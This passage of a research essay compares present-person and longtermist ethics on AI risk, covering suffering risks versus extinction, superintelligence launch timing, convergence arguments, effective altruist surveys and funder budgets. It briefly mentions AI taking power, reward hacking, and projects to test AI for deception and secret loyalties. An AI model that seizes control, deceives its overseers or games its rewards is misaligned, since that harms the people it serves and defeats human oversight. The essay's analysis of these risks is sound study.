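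Althaus and Gloor argue that the danger is larger than it looks because it could arise in many ways. If there were ten independent routes to vast suffering, each with a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1%. They also think avoiding a terrible future may be easier than creating an excellent one, which requires getting many things right at once. They expected some of the best opportunities to still be available because few people worked on the problem.

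Tobias Baumann divides the argument into three claims: people should focus on the long-term future, give priority to reducing suffering, and concentrate on the worst outcomes. To support the third, he compares a future without severe suffering, one with about as much suffering as today, and one with suffering on an astronomical scale. The gap between the last two is so large that preventing the worst future could matter most even if it is unlikely.

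Rozas, in *Review of the book*, reports that Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) puts the probability of such a future at no less than 0.1%. This is a judgement, and there is no record of similar events to check it against. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020), Baumann accepts only moderate versions of his three claims. He considers work on suffering risks valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

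The definition of a suffering risk can make the case look stronger than it is. Rozas objects that if only total suffering counts, a few minutes of slight discomfort for everyone would make a galaxy full of wonderful lives qualify as a disaster. Althaus and Gloor accept something similar. They count a future with 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings and 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones as a suffering risk, even though it has ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. A comparison with extinction therefore has to consider a future's happiness as well as its suffering.

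### A 1% risk of a terrible future and a 10% risk of extinction

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of a terrible future and an 89% chance of a good one. Suppose also that, if suffering and happiness count equally, the terrible future is ten times as bad as the good future is good. Extinction is given a value of zero, leaving aside the deaths of people now alive.

A safety programme could remove the extinction risk, and the additional surviving worlds would then have the same odds of turning out well or badly as those that would have survived anyway. Or it could remove the suffering risk by turning the terrible future into a good one. The table gives both gains as a percentage of the value of a good future. A weight of 10 means that ten units of happiness make up for one unit of suffering.

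| Weight given to suffering | Gain from removing the extinction risk | Gain from removing the suffering risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.3% | 6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 11% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 31% |
| 10 | −1.2% | 101% |
| 100 | −101% | 1,001% |

The two risks are equally important at a weight of 0.8. At equal weights, the suffering risk is only slightly more important, so the better programme would probably be whichever reduces its risk more cheaply. At a weight of 3, the suffering risk matters nearly five times as much.

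Althaus and Gloor's main point about extinction is that preventing it helps only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering in the future is higher than the rate at which a person would trade one for the other. If suffering is given more than 8.9 times the weight of happiness, preventing extinction does harm, because the expected suffering in the futures it makes possible outweighs the expected happiness.

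The results depend heavily on the assumed 1%. At Baumann's minimum of 0.1%, the suffering risk becomes more important only at a weight of about 9, and survival stops being worthwhile only at about 90. Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. On that estimate, hardly anyone would want to stop protecting humanity's future, but Althaus and Gloor consider the estimate far too confident. They point out that technology has been much worse for animals than for people because of factory farming.

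### Living victims and future victims

On the present-person view, a terrible future matters only if people now alive are among its victims. If everyone now alive were a victim, the table would also describe the stakes for each living person, with a good life in place of a good future. But most victims would probably be digital minds that do not exist yet. If living people suffered in only one terrible future in a hundred and were unharmed in the others, the extinction risk would be about 90 times as important as the risk of a terrible future at equal weights. Someone who gave suffering a weight of 100 would still consider the two risks about equally important.

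Asymmetric person-affecting views, on which future misery counts but missing happiness does not, give very different results. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, works out what such a view could recommend when outcomes are uncertain. He starts with a world where only Adam exists and has a good life, and asks whether to create Eve, Cain and Abel as well. Eve and Cain would have good lives, but Abel's would be slightly bad. If only complaints matter, it would be wrong to create the three of them, because Abel would have a complaint and people who never exist have none. Any long future will contain some bad lives, so this reasoning seems to favour extinction.

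Thomas does not find that convincing. He thinks the good lives of Eve and Cain can justify creating Abel, even though they cannot make it a duty. He sketches a view that considers three things:

- the welfare of people who will exist whatever happens
- the welfare of future people, up to the number who would exist under either option, even if they would be different people
- the welfare of any additional people, but only if their lives would be bad on balance

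When outcomes are uncertain, the view uses expected numbers of people and their expected total welfare.

In the example, with equal weights, preventing extinction would add people whose lives are good on balance. On Thomas's view, adding them does not count as a benefit, so removing the 10% extinction risk is worth only the 820 million present lives it saves in expectation. If the good and terrible futures contain equally many people, removing the suffering risk improves future lives without adding any, so the benefit counts in full. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, removing the suffering risk is worth as much as 11 trillion good lives, or about 13,000 times as much as removing the extinction risk. The suffering risk would remain more important as long as its probability was above about one in 1.3 million.

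This view could also affect decisions about delaying superintelligence. Suppose delaying it by another year would shorten the lives of people now alive, on average, and its only other effect would be a lower risk of extinction. On a "hard" version of the asymmetry, the delay would be wrong, because creating happy people cannot justify making existing people worse off. On a "soft" version, the delay would be permissible but not required. If the delay also made a miserable future less likely, either version could require it. Thomas concludes that a great many such views would support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

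### Longtermists who doubt that a large future is good

Longtermists who focus on suffering may see little reason to make a large future more likely. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) expects space settlement to increase total suffering. He recommends trying to improve such a future if it happens, rather than to bring it about.

Refuges illustrate the disagreement. Althaus and Gloor suspect that a civilisation rebuilt by survivors might have worse values and more dangerous arms races than ours. A longtermist who shares this suspicion might refuse to fund a refuge, as would someone concerned only with people alive today.

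Uncertainty about the value of the long-term future can have a similar effect. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that people may have little or no idea whether that future will be good or bad overall. If that ignorance is deep enough, he finds, certain global health charities become more cost-effective than reducing existential risk. A longtermist could then give to the same charities as a donor who focuses on people alive today and thinks the AI risk is low.

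Longtermists usually reply that if humanity survives, people can think carefully about whether a large future is desirable, whereas extinction cannot be undone. DiGiovanni answers that the futures with the most suffering tend to be those in which human values no longer guide events, which might happen because an AI has taken power or because settlements are too far apart to coordinate. The longtermist reply therefore supports keeping humans in control of AI more strongly than it supports survival of any kind.

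Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, objects to the gamble itself. The victims of a terrible future would mostly not be the people who would have been happy in a good one, and they would never have consented to the risk. He thinks it is especially wrong to risk someone's extreme suffering for a "pure benefit" to others, meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. He therefore argues that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that do not increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering. His argument is more persuasive against settling space to create happy people than against preventing an AI catastrophe, because saving eight billion people from being killed is not a pure benefit.

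### Safety work that all sides can support

A war between AI systems could kill people now alive, end humanity or create vast suffering, so work to prevent one makes sense on every view. So does protecting AI systems from theft by cruel or reckless people, as do agreements between companies that reduce the pressure to race. Inoculation prompting is useful too, because reward hacking is a problem for anyone who uses AI. Taylor's plan to identify and measure the traits that make AI systems prone to conflict could help everyone decide which systems are too dangerous to use.

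Alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, is more controversial. In his book, Baumann recommends AI safety as one of the best ways to reduce suffering risks. DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces these risks. He agrees that an uncontrolled AI might cause suffering as a by-product or start destructive conflicts, but he thinks better alignment could also give a cruel ruler more control over AI, spread human-like civilisations that neglect digital minds, or make a near miss more likely.

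In the example above, a small increase in the chance of the terrible future could make alignment research harmful on balance. Suppose the research lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. At equal weights, and leaving aside present deaths, it does more harm than good if more than about 0.09 of that point goes to the terrible future instead of a good one. If suffering has a weight of 10, the limit is about 0.01. On the present-person view, the research would save 82 million lives in expectation, and the added suffering risk would matter only if living people were among the victims.

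Nobody has measured this side effect, and alignment could also reduce the risk of suffering, so the concern is a better reason to guard against near misses than to oppose alignment research. Developers could, for example, avoid designs in which a single reversed sign would make an AI designed to prevent suffering cause it instead.

Campaigns to extend moral concern to animals and digital minds are also disputed. They could prevent the neglect of these beings, but DiGiovanni warns that people who value such beings might create far more of them, some with miserable lives. Baumann also warns that the campaigns could backfire, though Rozas thinks this is much less likely than a good result. On the present-person view, the campaigns have little value unless they also help people alive today.

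### Doubts about whether the work can succeed

The future may be too unpredictable for anyone to know which efforts will reduce suffering. Baumann notes that later generations can reverse most of what people do now, and that each person's influence shrinks as the number of future decision-makers grows. DiGiovanni replies that people can try to influence early events that would cause lock-in, such as the rise of an AI that can preserve its goals. They would then need to predict decades instead of millions of years, but researchers would still need to know which early outcomes lead to less suffering.

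The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem and studies how its own projects could make matters worse. It sought $400,000 for 2026, enough to save about 80 children at $5,000 each. On Thomas's view, with the example's numbers, giving the money to the Center would be better than saving the children if the Center's work removed one part in 137 billion of the suffering risk. A present-person donor who thought living people would suffer in 1% of the terrible futures would need the work to remove about one part in 113,000. The same donor could support work against the 10% extinction risk if it removed only one part in ten million of that risk.

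So much is at stake that almost any chance of success, even one in 137 billion, justifies the grant, but an equally small chance of making things worse would cancel that out. Rozas criticises Baumann's book for overlooking this problem with expected values. He suggests that people who distrust tiny probabilities could still work on less extreme but more likely kinds of suffering.

People with different values could also waste their efforts by working against each other. DiGiovanni points out that if one group lobbies governments to settle space and another lobbies against it, both may spend their money and change nothing. They would do better to agree that any settlement must include protections against severe suffering. Althaus and Gloor likewise urge people focused on suffering to compromise with those who want humanity to have a vast future, and to work on what could go wrong in that future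 instead of opposing efforts to help humanity survive.

Such a compromise is easiest when protections require little sacrifice, and would be harder to maintain if preventing a terrible future meant giving up most of a good one. In the example, leaving aside present deaths, someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would accept at most about a 12% loss in the value of the good future to remove the suffering risk. Someone who gives suffering a weight of 10 would prefer no future to one that leaves the risk in place.

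## What the cases share, and whether the agreement should arouse suspicion

Across the nine decisions, the two moral views agree most on whether AI safety deserves serious work and least on how long to wait for it. The table gives a typical version of each decision and an assumption that would change the result.

| Decision | Present-person view | Longtermism | How far apart | What would change the result |
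|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion government programme | Fund it | Fund it and much more, including refuges | Close on this programme, far apart on the total | If it cut the decade's risk by less than about 0.08 points, it would cost more than it was worth to Americans alive today |
| Share of GDP, at a 1% risk | 0% | 17% | Far apart | A risk above 2.4% would justify some spending for present people |
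| $1 billion grant, at a 0.1% risk | Malaria nets | AI safety | Opposite choices | Present people could gain more from AI work that also prevents survivable disasters |
| Launch now or never | Launch if the risk is below 97% | Launch at almost any risk | Very close | A longtermist who expected a safer chance later would wait |
| Launch date, at a 20% risk | In about 8 years | In about 29 years | 21 years | With a background existential risk of 1% a year, both would choose about 8 years |
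| 75-day wait or fifty-year ban | Wait if the risk is above 7%, ban only if it is above 66% | Wait above 1%, ban above 4.9% | Close on the wait, far apart on the ban | Much slower ageing would lower the 66% to about 9% |
| One-year delay to prevent a permanent regime that makes life 10% worse | Worthwhile if it cuts the chance by 7.6 points | Worthwhile if it cuts the chance by 0.1 points | 76-fold | A longtermist would care far less if such regimes usually collapsed within a century |
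| Programme to improve the future | Fund better AI character, but not rules for space | Fund both, perhaps ahead of work on extinction | Far apart, except on AI character | If early choices soon faded, a longtermist would put survival first |
| Extreme suffering, with a 1% risk of it and a 10% risk of extinction | Extinction matters about 90 times as much | The two matter about equally | 90-fold | If everyone now alive would be a victim, the views would agree |

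### Importance, ranking, amount and pace

AI safety is important on both views unless the risk is very low. In the example of the $1 billion grant, a donor who counts present lives should prefer AI safety to malaria nets once the risk of an immediate catastrophe exceeds about one in 400. The American government could justify the same grant at a risk of about one in 5,200, even if it counted only Americans alive today and used Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions.

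Both views also support many of the same projects, such as testing AI systems for deception and protecting them from theft. They differ on projects that mostly help people who do not exist yet, including refuges and rules for space, and on how much priority to give disasters humanity could survive.

A higher risk narrows the disagreement about how much to spend. In the corrected version of Jones's model, a budget based on present lives achieves none of the longtermist budget's risk reduction when the initial risk is 1%, but most of it when the initial risk is 20%.

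The two views still disagree about timing, even when the risk is high. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year and the background existential risk is 0.1% a year. The best launch dates on the two views are then 16 years apart if the AI risk starts at 5%, 21 years apart at 20%, and 24 years apart at 80%. In the two higher-risk cases, people alive today do best to launch once the risk has fallen to roughly 8% to 12%, whereas a longtermist waits until it is about 1%. Getting from one level to the other takes more than 20 years, however high the risk was at the start. The usual claim that the moral difference stops mattering when the risk is high and near is therefore roughly right for budgets, but it holds for launch dates only if safety work is very fast or other dangers make waiting risky for everyone.

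### The opera and human welfare

Gregory Lewis's 2016 essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* gives a general reason to expect disagreements like these. Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor replies that she is mainly interested in human welfare, Oliver tells her that donating to the opera is the best way to improve that too.

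Oliver's second claim is surprising even if the arts are good for people. Lewis accepts that most good causes help one another to some extent, so learning that a project is best by one standard should make us think better of it by another. But many other projects will be nearly as good by the first standard, and one of them will probably do better by the second. Specialisation makes it even less likely that the same project is best by both. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite runners train in ways that do little for their throwing.

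Lewis thinks the same option is more likely to be best by both standards when there are few options, when the standards are very closely related, or when a few options are enormously better than the rest. Otherwise, he thinks Eleanor should suspect that Oliver was already fond of the opera and then looked for reasons to support it. That would not prove Oliver wrong, so Lewis advises her to keep listening but give his arguments less weight.

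One sign of this bias is that a person changes a fundamental belief but keeps doing the same things. Lewis's main examples are people who come to believe that the far future matters most, then conclude that the best way to help it is to support the poverty or animal charities they already preferred. He admits he has made such arguments for global poverty himself. He could not think of good examples among people who work on the far future, and he attributes this to his own bias or to the obscurity of their causes.

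The convergence claim about AI could be such an example. Someone who entered the field for the sake of future generations has an obvious motive to believe that the same work is also best for people alive today. Lewis recommends searching directly for what is best by the new standard, in this case the benefit to people alive today. In 2018 he did this for existential risk as a whole, and estimated that reducing it was a cost-effective way to help them but not the most cost-effective one.

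### Ten invented projects

The next table shows how two views can agree closely and still rank different projects first. The scores are invented and represent how much good each project does per dollar, out of ten.

| Project | Present-person score | Longtermist score |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI-designed pandemics | 10 | 7 |
| Testing AI for deception | 9 | 10 |
| Protecting AI systems from theft | 8 | 8 |
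| Controlling AI agents inside companies | 8 | 9 |
| Keeping AI errors out of nuclear command | 7 | 5 |
| Auditing AI for secret loyalties | 6 | 8 |
| Checking that countries obey a slowdown | 6 | 6 |
| Training AI to give honest advice | 5 | 6 |
| Defending businesses from AI cyberattacks | 4 | 3 |
| Recording minor chatbot accidents | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If they could fund only one project, someone concerned with present people would choose pandemics and a longtermist would choose tests for deception. If they could each fund five, four of their choices would be the same. If scores like these followed a bell curve with a correlation of about 0.8, both columns would have the same top project roughly half the time in a list of ten, and less often in a longer list.

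Lewis's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that one project is best on both views than against the claim that it is good on both. He himself says that whatever is best for one cause will probably be pretty good for another.

Climate policy offers a parallel. Burning less fossil fuel both slows global warming and cleans the air, so the two aims usually go together. But in a later forum discussion of Lewis's argument, one commenter pointed out that the best measures for each aim are different. Removing sulphur from diesel improves air quality a lot but does little for the climate. Replacing coal with gas is about a fifteenfold improvement for air pollution but only a twofold improvement for carbon emissions. The commenter added that someone who cares about deaths from both causes may do best with a measure that isn't the top option for either.

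The comment was a reply to a critic who thought people applied Lewis's warning too readily. The critic argued that when every attempt to help the distant future is speculative, a project that does very well by standards people can check is a reasonable guess at what will help. This argument is somewhat persuasive for attempts to improve society's values over centuries, but less so for extinction, whose main effect on humanity's future is easy to predict.

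### Why AI might be an exception

We have better reason to expect agreement about AI than about the opera, because extinction would both kill everyone alive today and prevent future generations from existing. A project that removes twice as much of the risk of extinction is therefore twice as good on either view. If AI projects did nothing except lower the chance of immediate extinction, the two views would rank them in the same order, however large the future might be.

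Real projects have other effects, such as delaying useful medicine, preventing disasters that most people would survive, or making it harder for a dictator to take over. When those effects matter, the rankings can differ. Even if the rankings matched perfectly, the two concerns could justify different levels of spending, because counting 10<sup>14</sup> future lives multiplies the benefit of every project by more than 12,000 without changing its cost.

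People also expect agreement because the field is short of money. If its best projects are still unfunded, both groups should want to fund them, whatever they think of the weaker ones. This argument supports a bigger budget on either view, but stops applying as the budget grows and returns diminish.

That growth may come quickly. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that spending a tenth of this each year would come to about $40 billion, although only part would go to AI safety.

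For now, the shortage is partly a shortage of people to investigate grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer of them, millions of dollars usually sit unspent for another year. Ranking projects therefore matters even when there is enough money for every good one, because a grantmaker who spends a month on pandemics has less time for tests for deception.

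### What effective altruists say and do

Surveys of effective altruists give some evidence of how far people's moral views affect their priorities. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* describes the 2022 survey, in which about 3,000 people rated a list of causes. 46% agreed that their impact on the very long-term future was the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. But about 64% gave their highest rating to at least one cause that the researchers classed as longtermist, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in six gave such a cause their highest rating without endorsing longtermism. About a quarter gave equal top ratings to a longtermist cause and a near-term one, such as global poverty.

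*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports on about 1,850 responses. 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health. People who endorsed longtermism tended to rate AI risk higher and global health lower, but ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security had little to do with respondents' philosophical views.

This counts against the convergence claim, because AI is the danger for which the moral difference is supposed to matter least. But it is not conclusive. People who endorsed longtermism were also more willing to support projects with a small chance of a very large effect, and the analysis did not control for how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

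A commenter asked why anyone would class AI as a longtermist cause if it could kill people within ten years. One of the researchers replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to the longtermist category. But the category's label in the survey was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone worried only about living people could have chosen it too. The surveys also covered only whole causes, so they can't show whether people disagree over projects or launch dates.

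An earlier survey, Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, found that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future or catastrophic risks. Many people evidently do act on a change of mind, which Lewis worried was rare. But Lewis had also warned that such switches are weak evidence that the new cause is better, because most newcomers hear about global poverty first.

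Funders' decisions are more revealing because they involve money. Berger told Smith that his organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A donor who cared only about people alive today would have had much less reason to fund such a gamble. People who were willing to act when the danger looked remote therefore did a good deal to build the field that both groups now support.

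Berger himself changed his mind more because of facts than because of ethics. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that he spent most of his time there on global health and was at first sceptical of the AI work. He repeatedly expected AI progress to slow, but it didn't. The organisation's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it says it is continuing to expand because transformative AI may arrive soon, a reason that someone with either moral view could accept.

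Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also changed its vocabulary. It used to have a team called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", and now describes its work as building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. The forum post *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* attributes changes like this almost entirely to worries about longtermism's reputation. It warns that the new label may draw money toward AI and pandemics and away from longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes. Coefficient Giving has not abandoned that kind of work, however. It recommends Forethought, which publishes MacAskill's essays on improving the future, to other donors, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*.

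The growth of AI safety has not replaced global health either. In July 2026 the organisation raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, as it explains in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It now requires a health grant to save a year of healthy life for about $100, a standard half as demanding as before. This strengthens the relative case for AI safety as a way to help people alive today. If spending $1 billion on AI safety removes a hundredth of the risk of an immediate catastrophe, it helps them more than spending the same amount on health grants that only just meet the old standard, provided the risk is above about 0.65%. Under the new standard, the risk only has to be above about 0.33%.

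Expecting advanced AI soon has also encouraged Coefficient Giving to spend its health money faster. If AI goes well, the world could become so rich that it needs much less charity later, which is a reason to focus on helping children who are at risk now. A donor who expects advanced AI soon can therefore respond by buying more malaria nets.

### Dividing a budget between moral views

Someone unsure which view is right could follow the one they find more plausible, but large funders often divide their money between views. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four outlooks that guide its spending: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and concern for animals. The funder thinks there may be no common scale on which to compare them, so it generally gives each outlook a share of the money based on how credible that outlook seems.

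Coefficient Giving admits that if one outlook were clearly much better than the others, splitting the money would waste some of it. A charity that puts all its money into one idea does not risk ruin as an investor would. But a large funder would soon run out of excellent projects in a single area, which is a reason to diversify even for someone who thinks the outlooks can be compared on a common scale. A small donor does not have this problem, and Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for small donors to concentrate on one area.

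These four shares do not measure the balance between present and future people. The catastrophic risk outlook covers both extraordinary harm and the loss of humanity's potential, so a donor focused on either present or future people could support it. The global health outlook also reflects a preference for strong evidence and measurable results.

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* separates the moral views more carefully. Users fill an imaginary parliament with delegates for each view, in proportion to their confidence in it, and the delegates divide money among 19 hypothetical projects. Each view has a weight between 0 and 1 for each consideration, such as animals, future people and avoiding risk. Each project has a probability of success and a size, which represents how much good it would do if it succeeded.

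One of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to help pass safety laws. A person-affecting delegate rates the fund the same even if the future becomes thousands of times more valuable, because that delegate counts only people who already exist. The effect on the whole parliament depends on the voting method. When Rethink Priorities increased the project's size tenfold, it won funding both under a method that maximises expected value across all the views and under one in which the delegates bargain. It still did badly under approval voting, which favours projects that many delegates find acceptable.

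Rethink Priorities also built a parliament to resemble the effective altruism movement, using a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. The delegates considered nine projects, three each for global health, animals and catastrophic risks. When the parliament followed the most popular view, the money went to catastrophic risks. Maximising expected value divided it between AI and shrimp welfare, ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and three other methods spread it across several causes. These results show that being unsure between moral views does not by itself imply an even split. They don't show where anyone should give, because the projects are hypothetical and the scores are judgements.

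Maximising expected value can leave one view with almost no influence. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the present-person view and 1% confident in longtermism, and uses the low estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. Future people still receive about 125 times as much weight as everyone now alive. People who find this unacceptable could instead give each view a fixed share of the budget.

Among the ten invented projects, equal shares would fund work on both pandemics and deception. A small donor who could support only one project would do better to choose tests for deception, which have the highest combined score and are only slightly worse for people alive today than the best option.

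A launch date is harder to agree on, because superintelligence can't be launched both in eight years to suit one group and in 29 years to suit another. Bostrom warns that his paper leaves out factors that would affect which date is best all things considered. In the discussion that followed, he suggested treating the interests of existing people as one caucus in a moral parliament. On that approach, the short delays in his paper would be that caucus's opening position, and the longtermist delegates would ask for delays of decades.

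The two sides might settle on something like the 11-year compromise, which secures most of the longtermist's gain in safety and, with a realistic death rate, leaves people alive today almost no worse off. Those who speak for the present generation could agree to wait longer, until the risk is lower, if longtermists pay in return for medical research that keeps more people alive until the launch.
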